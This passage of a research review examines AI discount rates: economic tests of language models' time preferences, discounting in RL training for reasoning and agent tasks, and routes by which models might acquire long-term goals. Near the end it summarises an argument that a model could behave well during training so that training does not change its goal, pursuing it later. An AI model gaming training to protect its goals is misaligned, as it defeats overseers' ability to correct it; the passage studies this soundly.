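The formula assumes exponential discounting, with the same rate at every delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, which an uncertain hazard rate produces, a reward *A* after *t* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kt*). With *k* = 0.013 per day, $80 in 60 days is worth about $45 today, so a hyperbolic discounter takes $50 now instead. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $80 is worth about $12.30 today and the $50 about $8.70, so the same person prefers to wait for the $80. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because only the gap between the two dates matters.

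### Why choices may not reveal a discount rate

A respondent who finds $105 in a year as good as $100 now may not discount the future at all. There might be a 5% chance that the later payment never arrives. Or the respondent could put the $100 in an account that pays 5%, so even a perfectly patient person could sensibly take it now.

For a constant risk of non-payment *h* and a pure discount rate ρ, indifference requires

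$$100 = X\,e^{-(\rho+h)T}$$

A researcher can infer only the sum ρ + *h* from the choices. Asking about more delays doesn't separate the two, because their effects grow with *T* in the same way. The researcher would have to change the risk while keeping the delay fixed, or ask about rewards that nobody can invest.

Even a choice that looks hyperbolic can have another explanation. Suppose a respondent discounts exponentially at 5% a year but also wants an extra dollar for the bother of collecting a payment later:

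| Delay | Later amount as good as $100 now | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $101.42 | 16.9% |
| 1 year | $106.13 | 5.9% |
| 5 years | $129.40 | 5.2% |

The implied rate falls with delay, as it does in hyperbolic discounting, although the respondent's underlying rate never changes.

Researchers often ask language models to choose for somebody else. A model helping a user may pick what it predicts the user wants, or what financial advice usually recommends. Its answers would then reflect a belief about people or markets.

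### Sixteen models choosing for a user

The most careful measurements so far come from economic tests of language models. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later amount ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. Each model answered every question 20 times, explaining its choice, and the order of the options was reversed in half of the repetitions.

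For each model, they then looked for the annual rate that best matched its choices. A respondent who followed one rate exactly would take the $100 up to some cutoff and the later payment above it. The reliability score is one minus the average gap between that ideal pattern and what the model chose. A score of 1 means that a single rate explains every choice. A model that tossed a coin each time would score about 0.5, so the scale effectively starts there. The results, from the lowest rate to the highest, were:

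| Model | Implied annual rate | Rate at 1 month | Rate at 5 years | Reliability | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 | on |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0.94 | on |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.94 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.90 | on |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 | on |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 | off |
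| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 | on |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 0.82 | off |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 | none |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 12.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 | off |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% | 0.75 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.5% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 0.88 | off |
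| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 | on |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 | none |

All but one of the models scored at least 0.80 for reliability, and newer models tended to score higher. GPT-5 came closest to following a single rate. In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told the models what annual rate the user wanted them to apply. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time, so their answers to the main questions don't come from an inability to do the sums. (It also means that one sentence in the prompt is enough to replace whatever rate a model would otherwise use.)

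One study checked the effect of wording by giving the user one of 36 names and repeating the test on six models. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied discount rates, and the names had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the rates are not noise. But a name is a very small change, and a model that ignores it could still give very different rates when asked a different kind of question.

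The discount rates at different delays fit neither standard theory of discounting very well. Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month, and another tied between one month and five years. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell with each longer delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Several Claude models had their highest rate at five years.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the high rates at one month might reflect the cost of switching. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, which implies a rate of more than 58% a year. In the answer they quote, it explained that cash in hand can cover emergencies, that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 wasn't worth a month of keeping track. None of these reasons requires the model to value the future less. A model's explanation may not be the real cause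 of its choice, but if it were, the choice would look the same as one caused by discounting.

Fourteen of the 16 rates also fall between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is about what a person might expect to earn on savings or investments. A model that had learned from financial writing to compare every delayed payment with a typical return would reliably produce rates like these.

### Whether heavily trained models are more patient

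If undiscounted reinforcement learning made models patient in general, we might expect the models that had the most of it to have lower discount rates. There is some sign of this. The six models that ran with reasoning on, which developers typically train with a lot of reinforcement learning, have a median rate of 4.9%, compared with about 6.8% for the other ten.

The comparison is weak, though, even as a correlation. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, yet its rate is lower than GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a reasoning model with almost the highest rate, about twice that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Claude models can also reason at length, but Fish and colleagues left that mode off, so the grouping mixes up how developers trained a model with how it ran during the test.

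Even a cleaner grouping of the models couldn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. The models also differ in size, pretraining text, instruction tuning and release date, any of which could affect how they answer a question about money. And if developers trained nearly all of them at γ = 1, as is usual, their discount factors hardly differ. The right comparison would train copies of one model at different discount factors and ask each copy the same questions.

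Even that experiment might show no difference in the rates, because training episodes are so much shorter than the delays in the questions. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. Over those 20 seconds, a rate of 4.9% a year lowers the value of a reward by about three millionths of one per cent, whereas γ = 0.999 per token lowers it by 63%. Training on episodes that last seconds or minutes doesn't directly reward any particular answer to a question about rewards next year.

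### Refusing twenty times the money

Smaller models give much less orderly results. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3 family a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience, with 27 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount after some days. The models' answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate *k* below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for human respondents, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply.

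Discounting that is less steep than in humans can still be very steep. At *k* = 0.013, a person would need about $575 in a year to give up $100 now. At a rate three to eight times lower, the figure for a model would be roughly $160 to $260. For the models that Fish and colleagues tested, it would be between $104 and $112. The two studies used different models, and a questionnaire about amounts under $100 may be a poor guide to choices over a full year, but a rate from one test clearly can't be applied to the other.

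Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the low rates directly. For each of the 27 questions, they searched for the later amount at which the model would switch, going up to 20 times the immediate one. When Qwen3-4B reasoned aloud, it sometimes never switched. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, mentioning possible inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later amount was $620. That last choice implies a *k* of at least 2.7 per day, more than 500 times the upper limit from the questionnaire.

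Reasoning aloud had a different effect on Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family with twice as many parameters. The questionnaire was originally used to compare heroin users with other people, so some prompts told the model to answer as a heroin user. With this prompt, the 4B model became more impatient and had no switching point on 24 of the 27 questions, while the 8B model became more patient overall. In one case the 8B model chose to wait 117 days for the same amount it could have had immediately, and described this as practice in impulse control. Yet with the same prompt it turned down $1,380 in 91 days for $69 today.

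Context affects human choices too, and people answer differently when they play a role. But these results are stronger evidence against a single time preference because no discount rate can explain them. Someone who waits four months for no gain and then refuses to wait three months for a twentyfold gain is not simply patient or impatient. Near the switching points, a difference of one dollar could also reverse a choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable preference function, but they limit this claim to the Qwen3 models they tested, which are small by current standards.

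### Money that arrives after the deadline

In a broader test, 30 models chose between two investments. One pays $20,000 in six months, and the other pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts for each model stated a date by which the outcome matters. If that date is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so the right answer doesn't depend on how patient the model is.

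About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the main model in the study, chose the money that would arrive too late, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. When the deadline was two years away, swapping the options changed its answer every time. The original Qwen3-4B made the wrong choice about three-quarters of the time.

The strongest models did much better, with the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few others choosing correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the Claude results somewhat less weight because these models switched abruptly from the early payment to the late one when the deadline reached ten years, which the researchers take as a sign of a simple rule. But the payments came at six months and ten years, so an abrupt switch at ten years is the correct response. The better evidence for a simple rule is that the smaller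 Claude models' choices began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed almost perfectly consistent at those deadlines too.

Without a stated deadline, the models had to fall back on their own default, and some of the strong ones turned out not to have one:

| Model | Chose the ten-year option when it came second | Chose the ten-year option when it came first |
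|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended mostly on the order of the options. It chose the later money 62% of the time overall, but that rate doesn't show that the model is moderately patient.

The consistent models' choices are also weak evidence of their discount rates. A model with any rate below about 17% a year would take $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months, and the larger amounts are attractive even at rates of 28% or more. GPT-5.4 was the most responsive to the amount among the models for which the study reports this breakdown. It took the later payment 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at the larger amounts, which could mean that it discounts at something near 17%, or that it accounts for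 the risk of something going wrong in ten years.

### Instructions and delays that some models ignore

In an older study, *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can change their attitude to time when asked. They gave 12 models lists of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The models had to reply with only the number of the first question where they would choose the later payment. Some prompts told them to be future-oriented and others to be present-oriented.

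Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini clearly followed both instructions. Those two models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o tended to discount more when told to think about the future. Grok 3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model's answers were spread across the list. No model's answers varied with the country it was supposed to live in.

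DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini are both reasoning models, and their ordinary counterparts from the same companies failed the test. Reinforcement learning may have helped them, apparently by improving their ability to follow instructions about time. A model that becomes patient or impatient on request shows that it understands the idea, but it could still have any default discount rate, or no default at all.

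The format of this test also makes failures hard to interpret. The models had to work through eight questions and report a switching point without writing anything else, which is awkward for a model that reasons in text. The scale was also coarse. Its highest discount factor was 0.95, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 67% a year if it covers four weeks. All the rates that Fish and colleagues measured would fall at the patient end of that scale.

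Reasoning before the answer doesn't always produce sensible discounting. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models were more consistent with standard axioms of rational choice when they reasoned first. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly as a calculation of average winnings would recommend. They then varied the delay *d* and the extra percentage *p* that the model would get for waiting, and fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

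$$P(\text{later})=\sigma(b_0+b_d\,d+b_p\,p)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, so each extra unit of delay requires an extra premium of −*b*ᵈ/*b*ᵖ. For anyone who discounts the future, this should be positive. For Qwen3-4B it was negative, meaning that the model needed less compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, although its discounting was weak over short delays.

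The smaller model's choices were coherent about risk but not about time, so a high score for general rationality doesn't guarantee a meaningful discount rate. The difference between the two model sizes also fits Fish and colleagues' finding that more capable models tended to be more reliable.

### Steering the choice from inside

One possible reply to the sceptical view is that a model has a real time preference but expresses it badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for such a preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Several methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35. In one, they replaced a single component's activations with those from a different prompt and checked whether the model's choice changed.

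Within that region, time horizons from seconds to centuries lie roughly in order. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer, this graded information becomes a sharp division between choosing the near option and choosing the distant one, and the model loses much of the detail about how far away the future is.

Adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, and adding the opposite pattern made short-term answers more likely. Open-ended responses also shifted from dealing with immediate problems to discussing strategy. A somewhat stronger intervention damaged the quality of the text.

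This shows that the model's choices about time depend on something inside it and not only on accidents of wording, but it doesn't show that the model has a discount rate. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, the same network nearly always chose whichever option came first, even though its activations place time horizons roughly in order. The model's activation along a direction that makes long-term answers more likely could change with each prompt and have no usual value.

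### Predicting one choice from another

The case for a coherent time preference is strongest within one kind of question. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each make hundreds of choices that nearly fit a single discount rate, and the user's name has almost no effect on the models tested for it. These results do not look random. Fish and colleagues reasonably treat the scores mainly as a way to rank models, and they leave open whether a rate such as 5% would hold in other settings.

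Claude Haiku 4.5 took both main tests, so its results give a partial answer. Its discount rate for choices between $100 now and more later was 5.5%, with a reliability of 0.82. At that rate, $100,000 in ten years is worth as much as about $59,000 in six months, nearly three times the $20,000 on offer. The model should have chosen the later payment every time, regardless of the order of the options, but it did so only 23% of the time when that payment came first. The questions in the two tests differ in their stakes and wording, and risk could matter more over ten years, but these differences don't explain why the order of the options should matter so much.

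This model's discount rate therefore describes how it answers one type of question but doesn't predict how it answers another. The small Qwen3 models can be inconsistent even within a single questionnaire. The evidence for this view is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which handle deadlines well and mostly give the same answer in either order. However, the investment questions are too easy for a patient respondent to show whether a single rate explains their answers.

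Capable models may be acquiring a more stable way of choosing between payments. This could be a preference, or a better grasp of interest rates and of what users usually want. Either would raise reliability scores, but only a preference would give any reason to expect the same patience in choices that don't involve money.

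## Does removing the discount change how long a policy takes?

Ayoub and colleagues worked out what a very slight discount should do, then tested the effect directly by training copies of one model on the same maths problems, some with a discount and some without. The undiscounted models wrote longer solutions that were, on the whole, no more accurate.

### What a very slight discount rewards

Let *p* be a policy's success rate and *L* the average length of its successful responses. When γ is close to 1, the return is approximately

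$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

The discount then slightly reduces the reward for a successful response with each additional token. A failed response gets no reward at any length, so the discount creates no direct incentive to shorten it.

The approximation is accurate only when the total penalty is small. At γ = 0.999, it gives a 100-token success a value of 0.901, close to the exact 0.906, but it gives a 1,000-token success a value of 0.001, when the exact value is 0.368.

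Suppose one policy gets 80% of problems right with 1,000-token solutions, and another gets 79% right with 500-token solutions. At a discount of 0.001% per token, the more accurate policy has the higher return, 0.792 against 0.786. At 0.01% per token, the policy with shorter solutions does, 0.751 against 0.724. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for length shrinks towards zero while the gap in accuracy stays the same, so the more accurate policy has the higher return once the discount is small enough. If the two were equally accurate, the policy with shorter solutions would have the higher return at any discount above zero.

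A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest return at every discount factor γ from some point below 1 up to, but not including, 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies with that success rate, takes the least time on average when it succeeds.

They illustrate this with three policies. Policies A and B always succeed, in either three or four steps, but B takes the four-step route more often. Policy C stops after two steps and sometimes fails. If A takes the longer route 20% of the time, B takes it 60% of the time and C succeeds 90% of the time, the returns are:

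| Discount factor | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| 0.80 | 0.614 | 0.563 | 0.720 |

Policies A and B tie when there is no discount. Any discount puts A ahead of B, but when γ is below about 0.915, policy C beats both by trading accuracy for speed. Policy A is Blackwell optimal.

Ayoub and colleagues can guarantee that a safe γ exists only for a finite set of policies, because an infinite set might contain policies with ever smaller differences in accuracy. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so they consider the model as users might run it, always choosing its most likely next token. If the length of the text is capped, there are finitely many such policies. But their formula for a safe discount depends on the number of possible states, which for a language model includes every text it could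 write. The resulting discount is far too small to be useful in practice, so they chose γ by experiment.

### Twelve comparisons on maths problems

Ayoub and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with GRPO, with and without a discount. The reward was

$$R=\gamma^{K}\,r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

where *K* is the number of reasoning tokens. They left the final answer and the formatting undiscounted because discounting the whole response had cost between half a point and a point of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model sometimes dropped tags that the checker needed, or zeros from the end of a long number.

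They trained and tested the two smaller models on GSM8K and the harder MATH, averaging over three training runs and ten evaluations of each. They trained the two larger models on a different collection of problems and tested them on four other tests, averaging five evaluations on each. The table below lists the undiscounted result first in each pair.

| Model and test | Average tokens | Change in length | Accuracy |
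|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 → 170 | −22% | 91.1% → 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 → 109 | −13% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 → 385 | −22% | 64.8% → 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 → 258 | −22% | 24.5% → 24.8% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% | 51.0% → 61.0% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% | 14.0% → 19.3% |
| Phi-4, MINERVA | 554 → 318 | −43% | 28.5% → 29.9% |
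| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 1,060 → 708 | −33% | 36.9% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 737 → 582 | −21% | 50.0% → 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 891 → 700 | −22% | 10.0% → 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MINERVA | 522 → 437 | −16% | 27.2% → 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 798 → 684 | −14% | 35.1% → 34.8% |

Responses were shorter with the discount in all twelve comparisons. Accuracy rose in nine of them and fell in three, though most of the changes were tiny. The largest gains came on small tests. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to 1.6 problems.

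These averages include wrong answers, whereas the theory is about the length of correct ones. That hardly matters on GSM8K for a model that is right 91% of the time. But both versions of Phi-4 got more than 80% of the AIME problems wrong, so most of the 464-token reduction there probably came from shorter wrong answers. The discount doesn't reward those directly, so the model presumably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then became briefer on the others too.

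### How a tiny discount can have a large effect

Ayoub and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K at several discounts, the strongest only 0.00005% per token. They report that stronger discounts reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, and they attribute the lost accuracy to discounting too aggressively.

The discount was too small for that explanation. They capped these responses at 1,536 tokens, so even the strongest discount took less than 0.08% off the value of a correct answer. Under the discounted objective, shorter responses couldn't make up for losing even a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. If accuracy fell by more than that, the cause was how training responded to the discount, not how the objective ranks policies.

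GRPO's scaling is a likely cause. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, four with 150 tokens and four with 250. With no discount, every advantage is zero. With the strongest discount in the experiment, the rewards differ by about 0.00005. In its usual form, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, just as if the long ones had been wrong. (Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect when the discount is tiny.)

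A slight discount would then mostly affect problems that the model always solves, where undiscounted training does nothing to reduce padding. Its effect could also be much larger than its size suggests. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model that changes too fast under a discount can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

### What the extra length shows

Training without discounting left the models' solutions longer than necessary, since a slightly different reward could shorten them without lowering average accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B used about 48 more tokens per problem than it needed for the same score. By the definitions used here, those extra tokens were idle delay.

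The extra tokens are not evidence that the model preferred to take longer, because they could come from the starting model's habitual length or from length normalization in the optimizer. Ayoub and colleagues report no lengths from before training, so their tables don't show whether undiscounted training added the extra tokens or the starting model already produced them.

The GSM8K result is also some evidence against a strong form of the haste view. If every idle token carried a 0.01% risk of a fatal error, removing 48 of them should have raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 0.4 points, but it rose by 0.01 points. The risk from padding on these problems seems to have been too small for undiscounted training to remove the padding.

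Some delay can be useful even when average accuracy is equal. Both larger models lost a little accuracy on OLYMPIAD, so a few of the missing tokens may have helped there. The shorter solutions may also have used different reasoning, rather than the same reasoning without the padding.

### Other differences between the runs

Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and reported the one that gave the shortest responses among those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. The similar accuracy is therefore partly a result of how they chose γ, although they measured the final scores separately. The results show that some discount can shorten responses with little loss of accuracy, but not that a typical one will. They don't give the values of γ used in the twelve comparisons, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

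They also tried to train both versions of a model on a similar number of tokens. Shorter responses provide less text to learn from, so where this mattered they generated either more responses per problem for the discounted model or fewer for the undiscounted one. This is fair if the amount of text is what matters, but extra responses also give GRPO a better comparison within each group, which could explain some of the accuracy gains.

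The training penalized departures from a reference model, which the researchers periodically replaced with the current policy. A fixed reference would have kept pulling the policy back towards the starting model's length, whereas a moving one lets small changes add up. The researchers tuned the penalty for the undiscounted models and used the same settings for the discounted ones, so it probably didn't favour the discounted models' accuracy. But the reduction in length might have been smaller with a fixed reference.

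### A guessing game with an obvious shortcut

Multi-turn games make the effect of a discount easier to see. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the number was higher or lower. Halving the range each time finds the number in at most six guesses, while counting up from 1 takes about 25 on average. If the game allows 50 turns, both strategies always succeed, so an undiscounted objective ranks them equally.

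With lower values of γ, the model took fewer turns, approaching the number it would need if it repeatedly halved the range. Liu, Sims and colleagues report that the model learned this strategy only when γ was below 1. They also point out that GRPO effectively fixes γ at 1 when it treats a whole interaction as one action. Developers who use it that way often adjust the maximum number of turns instead, which adds a deadline to training in which early and late rewards are supposed to count equally.

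A discount doesn't change the number of turns if the starting model is already quick. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes training at γ = 0.9 on an easier version of the game, with numbers from 1 to 10. The average stayed at around three turns throughout training because the starting model already halved the range.

Experiments on simulated robots are less informative, because researchers often choose γ for its effect on success. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares γ values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on maze tasks and reports success rates but not the time taken. The best single value across all its tasks was 0.99. Changing γ also changed another setting that governs the method's time scale, so even the effect on success isn't due to discounting alone.

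### An agent that needed its extra turns

Few developers have tried discounting with language models since Ayoub and colleagues' experiments. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes setting γ below 1 as a largely unexplored way to control length.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *ProCredit*. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, the simulated apps mentioned earlier, at γ = 1 and at γ = 0.95 per turn, with three runs of each. After every turn, their method checks how many of a task's requirements the agent has met and rewards the change in that number. It then assigns credit both to the run as a whole and to each turn. They discounted only the per-turn credit, so this is not a pure comparison of a discounted objective with an undiscounted one.

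The discount made runs shorter at every level of difficulty, but it also lowered success:

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
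| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting cut turns that the medium and hard tasks required. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, fell the most, from 78.7% to 65.1% on the standard test set, though its discounted runs also varied widely.

A discount of 5% per turn halves the value of success about every 14 turns, so it can easily be steep enough to favor speed over accuracy. On medium tasks, the 9B model's discounted return was roughly 0.27 whether it was trained with or without the discount, assuming its successes took about the average number of turns. On hard tasks, the version trained with the discount did worse even on discounted return, at about 0.03 against 0.04. The discount seems to have interfered with learning on those tasks as well as encouraging speed.

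Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only when every attempt at a task succeeded. This favors the shortest success, which can remove idle turns. The 4B model's overall success rate hardly changed, but the 9B model's fell from 78.2% to 73.6%. On hard tasks, the 9B model took 28.1 turns instead of 31.2 and succeeded 15.4% of the time instead of 19.4%. It had apparently learned to be brief on tasks where that was harmless, then did the same on hard tasks, where it reduced success.

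Undiscounted training thus left unnecessary tokens in the maths solutions, but the turns it left in the agent's runs were mostly useful. However, the discounts differed enormously in size, and a much weaker one might have shortened the agent's runs without hurting its performance.

### A model that stopped pacing itself

A policy can also respond to time without a discount if the prompt gives it a deadline. *Interoception*, Singh's student report for a 2026 Stanford course, examined what training on correct answers does to this ability. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, worked on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. It reasoned in blocks of up to 128 tokens, and a simulator converted the tokens into seconds. After each block, the prompt gave the time used and the time remaining from a budget of 1 to 40 seconds.

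Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the budget and the time at which the model answered. Before training, the correlation was 0.79 and the model always answered, but only 15% of its answers were correct. After training with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 55% and the correlation was −0.01. The model took 4.3 times its budget on average and gave no answer on 42% of problems.

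The reward did not enforce the deadline, so the model lost no reward by ignoring it. More searching often helps in this puzzle, so much of the extra time was useful. The trained model had stopped adapting its pace to the prompt, which is different from being patient, since a patient agent would still hurry if a late answer were worthless.

Singh also tried rewarding the model for keeping to time. One method multiplied the reward for a late correct answer by the budget divided by the time taken. This gave 41% accuracy but a correlation of only 0.16. A small separate bonus for punctuality had no effect on pacing, and a larger one raised the correlation to 0.90 but left accuracy at 17%. Singh also trained this well-paced model further for correctness alone, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Accuracy rose to between 25% and 35%, but the correlation fell to about zero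 at every penalty strength.

The evidence is limited to one model, one puzzle and a simulated clock, with a single run at each setting. One run behaved quite differently from others with similar settings, which Singh attributes to chance. The run with 55% accuracy used a prompt without the instruction to answer when time was nearly up, so training doesn't fully explain its loss of pacing. But pacing also disappeared in several other runs, including all five that started from the well-paced model.

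## Does tolerance of delay carry over to other tasks and beyond the episode?

Suppose training at γ = 1 has taught an agent to write tests before it edits code, although this delays its reward by a few hundred steps. Besides persisting on this trained task, the agent might persist on new ones. For instance, it might compare forty suppliers before ordering office chairs, although its training included no purchasing. It might also care about outcomes after the episode, and spend part of its time on notes that will help only whoever maintains the program next year.

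Each of these needs its own evidence, because training affects them differently. Writing tests raises the chance of a reward, so training reinforces it directly. Training never scores the agent on buying chairs, so its persistence there depends on whether it learned something general about waiting or just a programming habit. The notes take up time and earn nothing before the episode ends, so training discourages them, if it affects them at all. An agent could therefore work patiently at any task without caring what happens afterwards, and an agent that cared a great deal about next year might rush through today's task to get on with something else.

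Changes of pace sometimes spread from one set of tasks to another. When Ma and colleagues applied a discount only to tasks on which every attempt succeeded, their 9B model also took fewer turns on hard tasks, even though it needed those turns. But such results measure how long a model works, which doesn't by itself show how it weighs early rewards against late ones.

### Six routes to long-term goals

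Concern for outcomes after the episode needs a separate explanation, since the reward stops there. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects other people's arguments, describes six such explanations. It calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode. Its running example is a stamp-collecting AI that might come to care about tomorrow's stamps even though it is rewarded at the end of each day only for that day's.

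A language model might pursue long-term goals by imitating people who have them. Its training data includes a great deal of text about far-sighted people, and if someone asks it how a famous executive would run a business, it could continue in character and adopt the executive's long-term ambitions. It might also learn a goal without a time limit because such a goal is simpler, an argument that Carlsmith examines.

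A third route is selection across episodes. Developers might train 100 stamp collectors in parallel and, every 50 days, copy the best 50 over the worst 50. A collector that gives up some stamps on Monday to get more on Tuesday would lose reward on Monday but be more likely to survive the copying. The essay suggests that engineers do something similar, though weaker, whenever they adjust a training run's settings and keep what works. It leaves open whether this effect is strong enough to matter.

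The reward can also depend on a forecast, as in Carlsmith's case of a judge who rewards behaviour for its expected long-term results. An agent that learns to make the same forecast and acts on it chooses actions for their effects long after the episode, even though it receives every reward during the episode.

A model with purely short-term goals might act for the long term as part of a trade. Suppose a model cares only about collecting stamps today. If someone offers it stamps now in return for payment tomorrow, it has a reason to make sure the money will be there. It might also help tomorrow's version of itself because it expects yesterday's version to have reasoned the same way. Training would discourage this cooperation between versions wherever it reduced the number of stamps the model collected that day.

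The last route starts with a collector that wants only blue stamps, so it passes up other colours and loses reward. If it came to care about blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour during training so that training would not change its goal and it could pursue blue stamps later. This would increase its reward, so training might favour the longer-term goal for a short-term gain. The essay suggests that training might do this rather than make the collector want all stamps, because correcting a complicated goal may require a larger change to the network than extending the goal it already has.

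In the comments, a reader ranks simplicity as the most likely route, followed by selection, forecasts and finally trade. The essay's author finds this order reasonable. These are guesses about systems that nobody had tested. None of the six routes requires γ = 1. A collector whose rewards were discounted hourly within each day could still imitate an ambitious executive or survive a round of copying. So if a model acquires long-term goals, that is little evidence that the lack of discounting produced them.

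### Far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted training

Selection across episodes is the route with the clearest experimental support. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
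| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that defects always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −1/2, so cooperation is better in the long run. With a discount factor γ, cooperating is better whenever γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent at γ = 0, where only the current reward counts and defecting is always better.

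The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. With ordinary training, agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth at regular intervals. Although the reward was the same and γ was still 0, many of these agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

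They found two reasons for this. Copying is based on agents' performance over more than one round, so the benefits of cooperating have time to arrive. Copying also picks up a correlation between cooperation and reward, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time and is therefore getting a better reward.

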